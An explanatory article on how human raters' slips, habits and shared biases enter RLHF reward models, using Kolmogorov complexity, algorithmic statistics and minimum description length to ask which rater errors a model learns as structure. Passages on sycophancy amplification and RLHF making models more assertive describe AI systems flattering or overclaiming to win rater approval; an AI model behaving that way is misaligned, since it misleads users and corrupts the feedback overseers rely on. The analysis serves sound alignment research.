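# Separating human values from rater error with algorithmic statistics

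## How do reward models learn from raters, and how do raters go wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then use its scores to train the other system. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets developers train for qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise more easily than they can define.

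Raters' judgments reflect their values, but also their slips, habits and shared biases, and a reward model can learn any of these. Algorithmic statistics is a branch of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of computer programs. It divides a single body of data into a structured part and a random remainder, which might help identify which regularities in the judgments a reward model should learn. So far, people have discussed this connection mainly on internet forums.

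### From comparisons to scores

Most raters compare outputs instead of grading them. A rater sees a prompt with two outputs and marks the better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a marketplace for paid study volunteers, and showed them two answers to one of their own queries side by side. They rated the pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The French government's site *compar:IA* (2026) collects comparisons by having members of the public vote on answers. For RLHF, however, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that raters are usually paid workers in managed data operations, often crowdworkers or contractors.

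The result is a long list of triples: a prompt $x$, the output $y^+$ that the rater preferred and the output $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The reward model $r$ takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

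The left side is the predicted probability that a rater marks $y^+$ as better. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the list as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the log loss, which for one comparison is

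$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The slope of this function gives the strength with which each label pushes on the gap between the two scores. If the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 90%, the label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.1. If the rater had picked the other output, the push would be 0.9 in the opposite direction. Surprising labels therefore push hardest, and many wrong labels are surprising. When 80 of 100 raters prefer the first of two outputs, the loss on those labels is lowest at a predicted probability of exactly 80%, a score gap of about 1.39, regardless of why the other 20 disagreed.

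A real reward model is not much more complicated. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built one from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, by adding a linear layer that turns the model's internal state into one score. It then trained the reward model on human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and found that one pass through the data worked best.

The scores then steer the training of the language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

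$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model after training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before it. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and a larger $\beta$ lets it move further. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the reward model gives one undeserved point to answers that agree with the user. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer, relative to an otherwise equal answer that doesn't agree, by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Best-of-$N$ sampling, a simpler way to use the scores, draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia argue that in both cases optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores but does not create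 it, and they trace the bias back to the comparisons.

### Three kinds of error, and a disagreement that is not one

A label is wrong here if it conflicts with the intended rule, which is the rule for judging outputs that the raters' values support and that the reward model is meant to learn. Developers ask raters because nobody has written this rule down. Raters apply it under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, sometimes to questions that have no clear answer.

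A **random slip** is a wrong label that follows no pattern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who twice scored the same useless answer, which repeated the prompt word for word. The rater gave it 1 one time and 47 the other, on a scale that goes up to 100, and probably hadn't read carefully when giving the 47. Another rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Those scores also follow no pattern, but they are less clearly errors because a greeting offers little to prefer.

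Slips can be common. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time. If their opinions had stayed fixed and each judgment had independently been a slip with probability $s$, agreement would be $1 - 2s(1-s)$, so 68% agreement corresponds to a slip rate of 20%. The sample is small and some participants may have changed their minds, so 20% is only a rough estimate.

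An **idiosyncratic error** is a wrong label that follows a habit peculiar to one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". If the instructions meant "helpful" to include comfort, and the prompt comes from someone who is grieving, this rater will still prefer the answer with more facts every time. Repeating the question does not expose the habit, because the rater is consistent. Stable habits do turn up in data. In a dataset examined in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged how pairs of sentences relate, and one of them chose "neutral" most often while another was the readiest to see a contradiction. Such a habit is an error only where it departs from the intended rule. Simulations do not always capture this consistency. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models raters who "consistently apply incorrect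 thresholds" by moving labels up or down one level with equal probability, which makes the direction of the error random.

A **shared error** is a wrong label that follows a pattern common to many raters. The standard example is a preference for longer answers, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces through several independent collections of comparisons. Expertise does not remove this preference. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. Length alone does not prove an error, since a longer answer may contain more of what a doctor needs. In this collection, however, clinicians rated about half of the longer answers as failing on accuracy, against 24% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may explain part of that difference, but length is still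 a poor measure of quality here.

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for some mistakes. With two options, it is the same as a standard model of "noisily rational" choice, in which people usually pick the better option and err more often when the two are close. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that such models leave out the systematic ways people depart from the best choice. A bias towards length is one such departure, and the formula can fit it only by scoring longer answers higher, as if the raters valued length.

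Adding raters reduces the effect of independent slips but does little against errors the raters share. If five raters vote on each comparison and each slips independently at the 20% rate used above, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if all five favour the longer answer where the intended rule favours the shorter, the vote is unanimous and wrong, and five hundred raters with the same bias would produce the same result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw this distinction for fatigue and distress. Effects that scatter around a stable preference average out, while a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and can enter the reward model. They describe the idea that working conditions shift raters' judgments in this way as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

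Some disagreements involve no error, because raters hold different values. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found raters split over matters of taste, such as whether an answer should be a list or paragraphs, and over whether a model should have refused a request on safety grounds. A rater who values caution and one who values candour can label the same refusal differently, and both labels can be correct given what each rater values. In the data, this can look exactly like an idiosyncratic error, since both are stable patterns tied to one person. Ghafouri and colleagues want to keep the two separate because the remedies differ. If raters misread an instruction, the instruction should be improved, but if their values differ, the model may need to treat people differently.

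### Patterned and random strings

Slips differ from the other cases in how briefly we can describe them, and this difference can be stated mathematically. A habit has a short description, such as "marks the longer answer as better", from which we can work out thousands of labels. Slips with no pattern can only be described by listing them.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. Here are two strings of 32 labels, with 1 where a rater marked the left output as better and 0 where the rater marked the right:

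`01010101010101010101010101010101`

`11010001011101001100101000111101`

The instruction "print 01 sixteen times" produces the first string. The shortest program for the second seems to be "print" followed by the string itself. The difference is small at this length because even the simplest program takes some bits, but it grows quickly as the strings get longer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row. A program for that string has to specify little more than the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A typical random string of the same length needs about 10,000 bits.

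Most strings are also random, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. That constant can be much larger than the complexity of a string of 32 labels, but it hardly matters for a very long string.

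Strings with a tendency but no strict pattern fall between the two extremes. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the record of $n$ tosses will have a complexity of roughly $0.47n$ bits. The record can be compressed because the coin is biased, but only this far, because the tails fall at random positions. Preference data resemble this case more than either of the two strings above.

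### Log loss as a code length

The figure of 0.47 also comes out of the reward model's loss, because log loss is itself a length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the connection through two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same inputs, in this case the prompts and pairs of outputs, and identical copies of the same model. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The best she can do is to give short codewords to the labels that the model considers likely and long ones to the rest. A label with predicted probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the log loss with the logarithm taken to base 2. (Over many labels the fractions of a bit add up to whole ones.)

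Suppose the reward model predicts a label with 90% confidence. If the prediction is right, the label costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits. If it is wrong, the cost is $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits. When such predictions come true nine times in ten, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 0.47 \text{ bits per label}$$

A model with no information about the raters' preferences would assign 50% to each side of a comparison, and each label would take one bit to encode. Overconfidence lengthens the code. For example, if a model assigned 99% to its predictions but was right only 90% of the time, each label would take 0.68 bits on average. Lowering a reward model's log loss therefore shortens the code for its labels, so fitting the labels and compressing them are the same task. This code length excludes the bits needed to describe the model itself, which a two-part code adds.

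Now suppose the raters share an error, a liking for longer responses. As an illustration, say that a model following the intended rule predicts 80% of the labels correctly, and that also accounting for the liking for length raises this to 90%. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each case, learning the error lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.47 bits per label. Over 10,000 comparisons, the reduction is about 2,500 bits, and a description of the liking for length could be far shorter than that.

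Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties in AI alignment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same worry in general form. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and concludes that the best predictor of their answers will predict the errors as well. By the arithmetic above, he is right about any error whose description takes fewer bits than it saves in encoding the labels. Every regularity that helps to predict the labels lowers the log loss, whether it comes from the raters' values or from their mistakes, so a learner needs something besides log loss to decide which regularities to leave out.

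## How does algorithmic statistics divide data into structure and noise?

Once we add the length of the model's description to the log loss, a regularity is worth including only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the model. Algorithmic statistics starts from this trade-off. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the approach at a conference in Tallinn. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi) dates the conference to 1973, while *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) quotes a report by the information theorist Thomas Cover that gives the year as 1974. Kolmogorov published only a few lines on the subject, and other mathematicians worked out most of the theory later.

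Classical statistics judges a method by its average performance over all the data a random process might produce. Kolmogorov wanted to relate one body of data to one model, without assuming that a random process produced the data. Gács and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because we only ever observe a tiny fraction of the possible cases of complex data such as video, so a method that does well on average can still fail on the data at hand.

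### Models as sets

In Kolmogorov's proposal, the data are a binary string $x$, and a model is a finite set $S$ of strings that contains $x$. We can think of the set as a partial description of $x$, which is more specific when the set is smaller. For example, the set of all 10,000-bit strings with exactly 9,000 ones fixes the length and the number of ones but not their order.

The complexity of a model, $K(S)$, is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of $S$ and then stops. To pick out $x$ from the list we state its position, which takes about $\log|S|$ bits, where $|S|$ is the number of members and the logarithm has base 2. The program and the position together form a two-part code for $x$, so

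$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log|S| + O(1)$$

The term $O(1)$ stands for a number of bits that does not depend on $x$ or $S$. A two-part code can't be much shorter than $K(x)$, because it is a way to compute $x$.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 9,000 times in 10,000 tosses. About $2^{4684}$ sequences have that many heads, so giving the position of the actual sequence in a list of them takes about 4,684 bits. Stating the number of tosses and the number of heads takes perhaps 30 more. The total is about 0.47 bits per toss, which matches the log loss for such a coin. The model contains the coin's bias, and the position records which tosses came up tails.

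In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of a record of planetary observations, the laws of gravity and the instrument settings belong in the model, and the measurement errors belong in the second part.

Every string allows many such divisions. The set of all strings of the same length is easy to describe but gives almost no information about $x$. The set $\{x\}$ fits perfectly, but its description includes every accident in the data. Gács and colleagues compare the problem to looking at a painting, where the relevant part may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. They look for a mathematical condition that determines the division without depending on that interest.

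### Typical members and sufficient models

A good model should leave no regularity in $x$ unexplained. The randomness deficiency measures how far a model falls short of this:

$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log|S| - K(x \mid S)$$

Here $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $S$ as input. A program can always identify $x$ by its position in a list of the members of $S$, so the deficiency can't fall much below zero. If it is close to zero, $x$ is a typical member of $S$. A large deficiency means that $x$ has some special feature that the model omits. For example, a position in the set of all 10,000-bit strings takes 10,000 bits to state, but a program that receives this set needs only a few bits to output the string of 10,000 ones, so the deficiency of that string is nearly 10,000.

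Few members of any set are atypical, for the same reason that few strings can be compressed. A typical member has every simple property that nearly all members share, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. For example, in nearly all strings that have a zero in every odd position, about half the bits in the even positions are ones. If such a string has twice as many ones as zeros in those even positions, it belongs to the set but is not typical of it.

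But typicality alone doesn't make a model good, because every string is typical of the set that contains only that string. A model can also include irrelevant information and still fit the data. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a random $n$-bit string $x$ and the set of all $n$-bit strings except $y$, an unrelated random string. The string $x$ is typical of this set, but any program that lists the set has to specify $y$, which wastes about $n$ bits.

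We can exclude such models by looking at the length of the whole code. A model is a sufficient statistic for $x$ if its two-part code is as short as the shortest description of $x$:

$$K(S) + \log|S| = K(x) + O(1)$$

The term "sufficient statistic" comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who used it for a quantity that summarises all the relevant information in a sample. If we toss a coin of unknown bias a fixed number of times, the number of heads is sufficient in Fisher's sense. Gács and colleagues prove that a function of the data is sufficient in Fisher's sense exactly when, with high probability, it is an algorithmic sufficient statistic.

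The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient model with the smallest $K(S)$. Its $K(S)$ bits are the structure in the data, and the remaining $\log|S|$ bits are the noise.

### A string that is half random and half zeros

Let $x$ be a string of 2,000 bits. The first 1,000 bits are random and have no shorter description, and the other 1,000 are zeros. A program for $x$ has to contain the random half but can produce the zeros with a short instruction, so $K(x)$ is about 1,000 bits. The table compares three models and ignores the few dozen bits that a program needs for basic instructions and for numbers such as 2,000.

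| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | about 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings of 2,000 bits that end in 1,000 zeros | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 |
| $x$ alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | about 0 |

If the model is the set of all strings, we use 1,000 bits to list the zeros one by one. This model is simple but not sufficient, and its deficiency of 1,000 bits is the size of the regularity it does not capture.

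The set of strings that end in zeros gives a total description length of 1,000 bits, which equals $K(x)$, so it is sufficient. A program given this set still needs 1,000 more bits to produce $x$, because the random half has no pattern to exploit. The model that contains $x$ alone has the same total only because its description includes the random half.

Many models lie between these last two. One is the set of strings that begin with the first 300 bits of $x$ and end in 1,000 zeros. Describing this model takes 300 bits and giving the position of $x$ in it takes 700, so it is sufficient too, and $x$ is typical of it. But those 300 bits are random, and we have only moved them from the position into the model. The set of strings that end in 1,000 zeros needs none of them, so it is the minimal sufficient statistic, to within the few dozen bits that the table ignores. The structure in $x$ is its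 length and the run of zeros, and the random half is noise.

Under this theory, less of the data can count as structure than we might expect. Suppose a string consists of one random block of 400 bits, repeated five times. Its shortest description takes about 400 bits. The set of all strings made of a 400-bit block repeated five times has almost no complexity, and picking out one member takes 400 bits, so this set is sufficient. The repetition is therefore structure, but the content of the block is noise, even though it appears throughout the string.

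### The structure function

Kolmogorov's structure function shows the best models of every complexity at once. For each limit $\alpha$ on the complexity of the model, it gives the fewest bits that we still need to pick out $x$:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log|S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Because no two-part code can be much shorter than $K(x)$, the graph of $h_x$ can't fall noticeably below the line

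$$L(\alpha) = K(x) - \alpha$$

which is called the sufficiency line. The graph first meets this line at the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic. To the left of that point the best available models underfit, and to the right they include more and more of the noise.

For the string with the random half, $h_x(\alpha)$ is infinite when $\alpha$ is very small, because no program that short can list a set containing $x$. Once the limit allows a program that states the length of the string, the function drops to 2,000. A few bits later, the program can also state that the second half consists of zeros, and the function drops to 1,000, where it meets the sufficiency line. From there it falls by one bit for every bit added to the model, since each added bit can at best fix another random bit and so halve the set. The function reaches zero at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, where the model is $x$ alone.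 Plotted against $\alpha$ on a scale of hundreds of bits, it looks like a straight diagonal with a spike at its left end.

Kolmogorov described this shape in a 1974 abstract. He called a string "probabilistically random" in a positive sense if its curve reaches the diagonal at a small complexity and then follows it. A string is random in a merely negative sense if it has no short description but its curve stays above the diagonal until the models are complex. Such non-stochastic strings exist, but simple random processes hardly ever produce them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that almost any curve can occur if it falls by at least one bit for each added bit of complexity.

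Koppel later called the amount of structure in a string its sophistication. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, state the definition for sets as

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\; K(S) + \log|S| \le K(x) + c\}$$

where $c$ is a small tolerance. A string of zeros has low sophistication because it has a short description. A typical random string also has low sophistication, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is as high as possible, because the set of all strings of its length is already sufficient. Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that would be low for a cup of coffee before the cream mixes in and low again afterwards, but high for the swirls in between. Sophistication turned out to be low for the swirls as well, because a short random program can generate them.

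### Sets, distributions and functions

A reward model assigns probabilities to labels, so it isn't a set. The theory hardly changes if we use a computable probability distribution $P$ as the model. The second part of the code then takes $-\log P(x)$ bits, which is the log loss, and the total is

$$K(P) - \log P(x)$$

We can turn a set into a distribution by giving each of its members the probability $1/|S|$, which leaves the length of the second part unchanged. To turn a distribution into a set, we collect all the strings that are at least as probable as $x$. There are at most $1/P(x)$ of them, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than one, so the position of $x$ in the set takes no more than $-\log P(x)$ bits. The set's description is slightly longer than the distribution's because it must also state the cut-off, which adds at most a number of bits proportional to $\log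 n$ for a string of $n$ bits.

A model can also be a computable function $f$ that produces the data from an input $d$. The function then contains the structure and the input contains the noise. Koppel's original definition of sophistication used programs of this kind. In the notation of Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, it becomes

$$\mathrm{soph}(x) = \min\{K(f) : K(f) + l_x(f) = K(x) + O(1)\}$$

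where $l_x(f)$ is the length of the shortest input from which $f$ produces $x$. A distribution becomes a function if we build a code with short codewords for likely strings and let $f$ be the decoder. A function becomes a set if we run it on every input up to a certain length and collect the outputs. Vitányi proves that sufficient statistics carry over between all these kinds of model, with errors of order $\log n$. For 10,000 labels, $\log n$ is about 13, though the theorems allow a constant factor in front of it.

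The function must be total, meaning it produces an output for every input. A universal computer, which can run any program, is not total because some programs never stop. If we allowed it as a model, it would be sufficient for every string, with the string's shortest program as its input. Every string would then have almost no structure, because the universal computer has a fixed, short description. For the same reason, a program that lists a set must stop after the last element. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that otherwise the set of all strings with complexity up to $k$ would be a simple and well-fitting model for any string of complexity $k$.

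Vereshchagin and Vitányi also connect the structure function to prediction. They consider rules that predict each bit of $x$ from the bits before it. The lowest total log loss that any such rule of complexity up to $\alpha$ can achieve equals $h_x(\alpha)$, again with an error of order $\log n$.

### Why a short code leads to a good fit

Cover recalled spending "many long hours" trying to understand the motivation for Kolmogorov's approach. If we want a model that leaves no regularity unexplained, it seems more natural to minimise the randomness deficiency directly:

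$$\beta_x(\alpha) = \min\{\delta(x \mid S) : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi is that the two approaches agree. With errors of order $\log n$ in both $\alpha$ and the values of the functions,

$$\beta_x(\alpha) = h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x)$$

At a given complexity, the height of the structure function above the sufficiency line is the smallest deficiency that a model of that complexity can have. For the string that ends in zeros, if the complexity limit is too low for a model to describe the zeros, the height is $2{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$ bits, which is the deficiency in the first row of the table.

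One half of the theorem is easy to prove. By the definition of the deficiency, the excess length of a two-part code is

$$K(S) + \log|S| - K(x) = \delta(x \mid S) + \big[K(S) + K(x \mid S) - K(x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets can't be much less than zero, because describing $S$ and then using it to describe $x$ is one way to describe $x$. So if the excess is small, the deficiency is small too, which means a short code guarantees a good fit.

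The other half is harder, since a model can fit well and still have a long code. For example, the set of all $n$-bit strings except one random string $y$ has an excess of about $n$ bits. If the bracketed term is $k$ bits, the model contains about $k$ bits of information that we could not work out from $x$. Vereshchagin and Shen show that $x$ must then belong to roughly $2^k$ sets of similar size and complexity. We can use these sets to construct a new one that contains $x$, fits at least about as well, and is simpler by about $k$ bits. In the example, the set of all $n$-bit strings is one such set.

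A model with the shortest two-part code for its level of complexity therefore also has nearly the best fit. The set without $y$ is a counterexample to the converse. The theorem holds with certainty for each individual string, even if the process that generated the data is not among the models.

No algorithm can compute the smallest deficiency, $\beta_x(\alpha)$, or even approach it steadily from above or below. For a single model, an algorithm can raise a lower estimate of the deficiency step by step, but no algorithm can confirm in general that the deficiency is small. For code length, by contrast, we can keep searching for shorter programs and save the shortest one found so far. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of scientists who propose rival explanations of the same data. None can prove that their explanation accounts for every regularity, but each can add the length of their program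 to the number of bits for the data's position, and they can compare the totals.

The second part of the code has to be the full $\log|S|$, or log loss, rather than the shortest description of the data given the model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi demonstrate this with a string of $n$ zeros and two models, a fair coin and a coin that always gives zero. If we could describe the data in any way we liked, a short instruction to print $n$ zeros would work equally well with either coin, and we would have no reason to prefer one. Under log loss, the string takes $n$ bits with the fair coin and none with the other.

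### Describing labels when the comparisons are known

Only the labels in preference data record the raters' judgments. If we tried to compress the prompts and outputs as well, most of the description would concern the text. We therefore treat the list of comparisons, $c$, as known, and let every program read it for free. If $x$ is now the string of labels, with 1 where the rater preferred the left output, the structure function becomes

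$$h_x(\alpha \mid c) = \min\{\log|S| : x \in S,\; K(S \mid c) \le \alpha\}$$

Vereshchagin and Vitányi define a conditional structure function in this way. A model is now sufficient if

$$K(S \mid c) + \log|S| = K(x \mid c) + O(1)$$

and the minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient model with the smallest $K(S \mid c)$. The other definitions change in the same way.

Suppose raters label 10,000 comparisons and choose the longer output in 9,000 of them. The 1,000 exceptions follow no pattern, and the developers randomly decide which output to show on the left. Without the comparisons, the labels would look like tosses of a fair coin. Their shortest description would take about 10,000 bits, and the minimal sufficient statistic would be the set of all strings of 10,000 labels.

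A program that can read the comparisons can predict each label by checking which output is longer. The model is the set of all label strings that differ from these predictions in exactly 1,000 places. If the rule and the number of exceptions take 200 bits to describe, and the position of the actual labels in this set takes 4,684 bits, as in the coin example, the total is about 4,900 bits. The rule is structure, and the places of the exceptions are noise. The calculation is the same whether raters value length or are misled by it.

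For a reward model, the first part of the code describes the model, and the second part is the model's total log loss on the labels, in bits. The contents of $c$ also matter. For example, if $c$ identifies the rater behind each label, a program can apply a different rule to each rater without having to describe who labelled what.

### Minimum description length

Since no program can compute $K$, a practical method needs another measure of complexity. The principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses codes that the analyst chooses in advance. It selects the model $M$ that minimises

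$$L(M) + L(x \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model in the chosen code and $L(x \mid M)$ is the length of the data when we encode them with the model's help. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, Rissanen took Kolmogorov complexity as an informal starting point but did not know about the minimal sufficient statistic.

An idealised form of MDL also minimises $K(S) + \log|S|$. All sufficient models tie under this rule. For the string that ends in zeros, it does not favour the set of strings with that ending over the set that contains only $x$. Choosing the minimal sufficient statistic breaks the tie in favour of the simpler model.

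In practice, analysts restrict the search to a manageable class of models, such as Markov chains, in which the probability of each bit depends on the $k$ bits before it. Such a chain has $2^k$ probabilities, one for each pattern of those $k$ bits. Suppose we have 10,000 tosses of a coin and state each probability with 7 bits. A model that ignores the earlier tosses has one probability and takes 7 bits. A chain that uses the previous ten tosses has 1,024 probabilities and takes 7,168 bits. If the tosses are independent, the longer chain will still fit some accidental patterns, but this will typically save fewer than 1,000 bits, so MDL selects the simpler model. If each toss really did depend on the previous ten, the saving could exceed the extra 7,161 bits, given enough data.

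MDL also has a theoretical guarantee. Grünwald and Vitányi cite a theorem by Barron and Cover showing that if the data come from one of the candidate distributions, two-part MDL will eventually find that distribution and will need only a reasonably small sample. The proof requires each model's complexity to be its length in an actual code. If the complexity measure doesn't correspond to any code, the method can keep selecting models that are too complex, however much data it receives.

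Grünwald and Vitányi stress that this preference for short descriptions is a strategy for learning, not an assumption that the world is simple. They consider it wise to prefer simple models as long as the sample is small, even when a very complex process generated the data.

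## Which rater errors count as noise, and which count as structure?

We can apply this division to an invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons. The intended rule decides every comparison, and describing it to a program that can read the comparisons takes 1,000 bits. Raters depart from the rule in 1,000 cases, so 10% of the labels are wrong. The calculations for this example do not come from the literature. They use ordinary MDL, which weights a bit of model and a bit of noise equally, and they ignore the few dozen bits needed to encode error rates and similar details.

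### Random slips

If the errors are random slips, the best model consists of the intended rule and the rate at which raters depart from it. The rule takes 1,000 bits. Given the rule and an error rate of 10%, the labels take 0.469 bits each, or 4,690 bits in all, for a total of 5,690. Without the rule, the labels would take 10,000 bits.

In a much smaller dataset, including the rule would not shorten the description. The rule saves 0.531 bits per label, so it needs about 1,900 labels to make up for its 1,000 bits. More slips raise that number. At a slip rate of 40%, the rule saves only 0.029 bits per label and needs about 34,000 labels. But as long as raters are right more often than wrong, random slips only increase the number of labels needed before the intended rule gives the shortest description.

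A model could also memorise the slips. They have no pattern, so listing them takes about 4,690 bits. The model would grow to 5,690 bits and leave nothing for the second part of the code, so the total would stay the same. Both models are sufficient, but the minimal sufficient statistic is the simpler one, which contains the intended rule and none of the slips. More data doesn't change this, because listing the extra slips adds as many bits to the model as it saves in the second part.

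### Errors that raters share

Now suppose that the same 1,000 labels are wrong because of a shared error, and that a 200-bit rule predicts exactly which ones. A model that contains both this rule and the intended rule reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, so the full description takes 1,200 bits. With the intended rule alone, it takes 5,690. If neither rule has a shorter description, the minimal sufficient statistic now includes the error, and the intended rule alone is not sufficient.

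Learning the error takes 200 bits and saves 0.469 bits per comparison, so it reduces the total number of bits after about 430 comparisons. Real datasets, such as the clinicians' comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, are often much larger.

Collecting more data makes this worse. Including the error shortens the code by about 270 bits with 1,000 comparisons, 4,490 bits with 10,000, and about 46,700 bits with 100,000. A small dataset does not reliably protect against the error either. With 1,500 comparisons, encoding the labels takes 1,500 bits without any rule, about 1,700 with the intended rule alone, and 1,200 with the intended rule and the error together. The shortest code therefore includes the error even when there is too little data for the intended rule alone to shorten it.

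Real biases are less regular than this. Suppose the 200-bit rule picks out 1,250 comparisons in which raters choose the wrong output 80% of the time, and raters make no errors elsewhere. There are still 1,000 wrong labels, and it now takes about 530 comparisons for the rule to save the 200 bits needed to describe it. In the affected comparisons, the model gives the wrong output an 80% probability, and so a higher score than the right one.

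The effect is milder if raters still choose the right output most of the time. If the rule picks out 2,500 comparisons in which raters err 40% of the time, it still saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 880 of them. But the model only becomes less confident in those cases and continues to score the right output higher.

Hosking and colleagues (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found a shared error that seems easy to describe. They used language models to generate answers of varying assertiveness, and an answer's assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors that people perceived in it. They also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that learned reward functions often give more weight to length or agreement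 with the user, and less to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to unreliable raters, who may lack knowledge or resources or have cognitive biases.

### Habits of a single rater

An error peculiar to one rater is worth learning only if learning it saves more bits on that rater's labels than it takes to describe the error. If a habit takes 60 bits to describe and spoils 10% of a rater's labels, learning it starts to save bits overall after about 128 labels from that rater.

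Whether such habits count as structure therefore depends on how the developers divide the comparisons among raters. Suppose 20 raters label 500 comparisons each, and each rater has a different 60-bit habit. Describing the habits takes 1,200 bits but reduces the total from 5,690 bits to 2,200. If 200 raters label 50 comparisons each, describing their habits takes 12,000 bits, far more than the 4,690 bits it could save. The errors therefore count as structure with 20 raters and as noise with 200, even though the number of wrong labels is the same.

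Learning raters' habits becomes worthwhile again when several raters share each habit. If each of the 200 raters has one of the same eight habits, describing the eight takes 480 bits. Stating which habit each rater has takes three bits per rater, or 600 bits, for a total of 1,080 bits.

All of this assumes that the learner knows who labelled what. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the output. If developers assign comparisons to the 20 raters at random and don't record their names, identifying the rater would take 4.3 bits for each label, about nine times what the habit saves. The learner could still notice that errors are more common where many of the habits apply. But if each habit applies to a random tenth of the comparisons, this saves only about 400 bits, less than the 1,200 bits needed to describe the habits.

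When raters are assigned by topic, the prompt can reveal who labelled a comparison. Suppose one of the 20 raters handles all the medical questions and always prefers the answer with more statistics. The learner can then encode this habit as a rule about medical questions. The rule takes a few more bits to describe than the habit alone, because it must specify the topic, but 500 labels are enough for it to save more bits than it takes to describe. The reward model would then apply one person's habit to every medical answer it scores.

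*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) describes experiments that could help detect such cases. One adds the annotator's identity to each example and checks whether the model performs better. Another trains a model to recognise the annotator from the example alone. A third uses different annotators for the training and test data. In that study the annotators also wrote the examples, so their style could reveal who they were. Raters in preference data usually write nothing, so the examples they were assigned are a more likely clue to their identity.

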